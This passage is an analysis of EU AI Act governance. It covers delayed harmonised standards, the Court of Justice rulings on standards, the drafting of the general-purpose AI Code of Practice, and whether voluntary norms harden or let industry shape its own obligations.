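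Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's decision and turned the latest dates into fixed ones. Companies now know when the duties begin, but they cannot begin earlier even if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the legislature grants another postponement. Under a recital, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but no date is given.

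The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Under the original start date of August 2026, the same tool would have had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

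### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by changing their procedure. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group, drawn from experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the end of 2026 as the target.

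There are serious objections to both steps. A small group has more control over the text than a large committee, and the working groups that would normally write the drafts receive them only for information and final comments. Skipping the vote is the more serious problem, because comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard, and a company could rely on a text with known, uncorrected faults. The Commission's review before citation would be the main remaining safeguard.

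CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They stressed that the enquiry stays open to all national members and interested parties, and that the experts in the small group come from the existing committee. These points answer the charge of secrecy better than they answer the complaint about uncorrected faults. The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission for more openness about the drafting (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

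The shortcuts have had little effect so far. EN 18286 went through a formal vote after all, and by late October 2026 the Commission had cited none of the other requested standards in the Official Journal. It took about three months to cite EN 18286 after the standard was adopted. At that pace, even a standard finished in December 2026 would not give a presumption of conformity before March 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties apply.

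### Standards before the Court of Justice

In 2016, the Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* (C-613/14) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone containing pyrite, which had damaged a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone, even though a private body had written it. The Court held that it could, because the Commission initiates and supervises the work on a harmonised standard and because citation gives the standard legal effects.

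If a national court needs to interpret a clause of EN 18286, it can therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice, as it could for an article of the Act. But the ruling did not make standards compulsory. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. By the same reasoning, a company that buys a faulty AI system could probably still sue the seller for breach of contract, even if the seller had followed every cited standard.

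If standards are part of the law, people should arguably be able to read them without paying. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

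An earlier case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), concerned international standards that an EU directive required for measuring cigarette emissions. The Court held in 2022 that standards the EU had not published could not bind the public, but could bind companies that had access to them through the standards bodies.

The dispute over access continues. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have separately sued the Commission over the release of standards based on their texts. The case affects AI because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones. iTeh Standards still sells EN 18286 as a paid download. The 2024 judgment gives people a strong argument when they ask the Commission for a copy of a standard, but it did not order the standards bodies to publish their texts for free. Its reasoning also does not clearly extend to drafts, because a standard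 has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission cites it.

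## Do these instruments harden voluntary norms, or let industry write its own obligations?

According to one of two competing accounts, the AI Act's voluntary texts harden, meaning that they become risky to ignore because authorities measure companies against them. Good evidence of this would be an authority citing a text against a company that had rejected it, or a company changing its conduct because of a text. A signature is weaker evidence, since a company may sign a text because it already complies with it.

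According to the other account, industry writes its own obligations. Companies that owe a legal duty influence the text explaining how to meet it, and end up with a lighter duty than the legislature enacted. A provision weakened without a good technical reason after companies objected would be much better evidence of this than the presence of many company experts on a drafting committee, which would not be enough on its own.

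Both accounts can be true, because companies can help write voluntary rules that authorities then apply almost like law.

### From the 2023 paper to Article 56

The codes of practice apparently go back to the French, German and Italian paper of November 2023. Its phrase "mandatory self-regulation" was odd, since self-regulation is normally voluntary. The three governments also wanted compulsory model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, and thought European standards could follow later.

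The Council's earlier position would have let the Commission extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament had proposed concrete legal duties for what it called foundation models. The final Act put the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and left their explanation to a voluntary code. The three governments therefore got their codes, but in addition to legal duties.

Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite the providers of the models to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups, academics and other businesses "may support the process". Giving providers a special role is reasonable, because only they owe the duties, only they can sign the code, and they know best how their models work. But these are better reasons to ask providers a lot of questions than to give them more time with the drafters than everyone else gets.

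### How thirteen experts wrote the GPAI Code

Much of what is publicly known about the drafting comes from a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright. He is well informed but not neutral. All the chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, so some of the best evidence on who influenced the text is still confidential.

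The AI Office opened a consultation in July 2024 and received 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting at the end of September. The Office appointed thirteen unpaid independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal.

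| Text | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, now with commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters by separate groups of authors |

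Participants could comment in writing on each draft. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs at four plenaries, where only a few people could speak, although the chairs could meet anyone who asked.

The chairs of the GPAI Code did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed. By contrast, standards bodies write harmonised standards by consensus, and companies or their associations prepare the codes under EU data protection law. If industry had written the GPAI Code that way, Meta probably would not have refused to sign it, and xAI probably would not have rejected two of its three chapters.

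Yet providers had leverage, because a code that no major company signed would have been nearly useless. According to the co-chair, the text published in July already reflected the red lines of all the key actors. Otherwise, the companies could hardly have signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board could hardly have assessed it, within three weeks. The Commission also had leverage, because it could have imposed common rules if the process had failed.

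Member states had little influence. The AI Board set up its group on general-purpose models only after drafting had begun, and no national authority was operating before drafting ended. The European Parliament was more involved than Article 56 requires, with consultations on every draft. Nobody held a formal vote, and no single body controlled the drafting, the signing and the assessment, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

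Campaigners also objected to the consultancies that the Commission hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest. This is a fair concern about the process, but a conflict of interest does not by itself show that a consultancy changed the text.

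### What the drafts weakened and restored

The treatment of fundamental rights changed late in the drafting. After the third draft, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary".

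The final text reversed part of this. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, finds that the chairs removed language that had played down fundamental rights. Providers must now take effects on these rights into account when they identify systemic risks, but they do not have to assess and mitigate every risk to these rights. A provider could consider discrimination, for example, and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

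The sequence of events is consistent with industry having caused the weaker draft and the MEPs the stronger final text, but it doesn't show why the chairs made either change. At most, it shows that objections from people other than providers could matter too. Several MEPs who had led the work on the Act later described the final text as a compromise that kept its core protections despite intense lobbying.

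Outside evaluation of models was also controversial. The final text requires independent assessments, which many companies presumably wanted to avoid, but ALLAI warns of potential loopholes.

The AI Office originally planned to appoint a chair to coordinate all the groups but never did, and their work diverged into three separate documents. This split may have mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because xAI could more plausibly sign just one of them.

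### The energy exemption

The best documented case of the Code requiring less than the Act concerns energy use. The Green Software Foundation explains that, under the Code, a provider may leave out its model's energy consumption if it lacks critical information from its supplier of computing power or hardware. This exception has a practical reason, since a developer that rents computing power may not know how much electricity the data centre used.

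However, the Act already deals with that problem. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources it used. Most developers should know at least roughly what those were, so the exemption seems wider than necessary.

According to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, the MEP who complained to the European Ombudsman, argued that the exemption violates the Act and makes its transparency duties unenforceable. The Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* describes the case as being about the Code and the guidelines on the Act, but Lagodinsky's complaint compares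 the Code with the Act itself.

The Ombudsman has since closed the inquiry, encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 8 October 2026). This does not amend the Code, and the Ombudsman cannot order a change. It is also unclear whether providers asked for the exemption. The case is good evidence that a voluntary text can fall short of the law it explains, but weaker evidence that industry was the cause.

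### Who writes the standards

The argument that industry shapes its own obligations is stronger for harmonised standards, because companies' experts take part directly in the drafting and the committee needs consensus. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry involvement in standard-setting and the wide discretion the Act leaves to providers could dilute the constraints on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision).

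Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards. It also objected that the committee's minutes are not public and that outsiders cannot find out who its members work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that the standards bodies have to settle technical questions and also make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. An engineer can measure how often a face recognition system misidentifies people, but deciding how many errors are acceptable is partly political.

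In its reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is relevant to the claim of domination but doesn't settle it, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on standards may have more influence than several volunteers. Outsiders also can't easily check the figures, since the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

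The Commission also argued that standards need technical expertise from industry, and that companies are their main users. It added that other interests have a real role in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this participation, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for standards work in all fields. Still, the Commission acknowledged that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

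The more convincing reply is that the Commission scrutinises the drafts. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which went against the interests of companies that already followed it.

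The Commission conceded less on secrecy. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law before a standard is cited, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman was not satisfied at first. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she wrote that the Commission had clarified its oversight role but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

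The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

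This decision clears the Commission of administrative failure, but it does not show that large companies have little influence on the standards. That was not quite the question before the Ombudsman, who can investigate only EU institutions and bodies, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Testing companies' influence properly would require comparing successive drafts with their comments on them, but these documents remain confidential.

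### Where voluntary texts have hardened

The template for the public summary of training data binds every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. The AI Office wrote the template itself, though it could have been part of the Code, since Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects a code should cover. The Office presented its preliminary ideas once to participants in the Code process and let them comment in writing.

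Article 53 requires providers to use the template, so it was never a voluntary norm that hardened, although it is sometimes counted as one. It is better evidence against the view that industry writes its own obligations, because the AI Office took a subject that matters greatly to AI companies out of the negotiations and decided it alone.

The study of Commitment 8, which the European Commission published in October 2026, is closer to real hardening. It reads the commitment's wording as lawyers read a statute, and it applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule of EU law should be read so that it achieves its purpose. These two principles belong to the interpretation of EU law, whereas lawyers also read contracts closely. The study then draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries to recommend what providers should do first.

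A company that signed a fairly open-ended promise may therefore find that the promise now has a detailed official interpretation. The company could still defend a different arrangement, but an AI Office official judging whether its risk management is adequate will probably start from the study's checklist. The think tank interface similarly argues that the whole Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

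The Code also adds substance to the Act in places. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act addresses the malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures on misuse prevention and cybersecurity. Companies that wanted only the lightest possible duties would not have written those measures into the Code. The strongest sign that voluntary norms are hardening is that the AI Office seems to have used the Code's chapters as a benchmark for companies that had not signed, though the source for this is one lawyer who represents providers.

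### What companies did before the Code

Hardening should also be visible in what companies do, most obviously in their safety frameworks. These set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to have such a framework.

Most of the leading companies already had a safety framework when the final Code appeared. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all done so before the Code was final. The Code therefore did not cause these companies to adopt their frameworks, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged some of them.

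This overlap fits both accounts. The Code hardened a voluntary norm by attaching legal consequences to a practice that companies had been free to abandon. But the companies had invented the practice, so their ideas about risk management were the natural starting point for the experts who wrote the chapter.

Later changes to the frameworks are hard to attribute to any one cause. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework from January 2026. A company that revised its framework that year may have been responding to California, to the EU, or to what it had learned about its own models. OpenAI's explanation of how its practices match the Code shows that the Code affects how the company describes its work, but not that it has changed the work itself.

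Changes that match the Code's more specific requirements would be better evidence of its influence. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and report serious incidents within set times. Their frameworks must also describe who holds each of the four risk responsibilities under Commitment 8. If a company created one of these roles only after July 2025 and gave it staff and a budget, the Code would be a likely cause. However, the model reports go to the AI Office, and companies don't have to publish them in full, so it is especially hard for outsiders to see the changes that would be easiest to trace to the Code.
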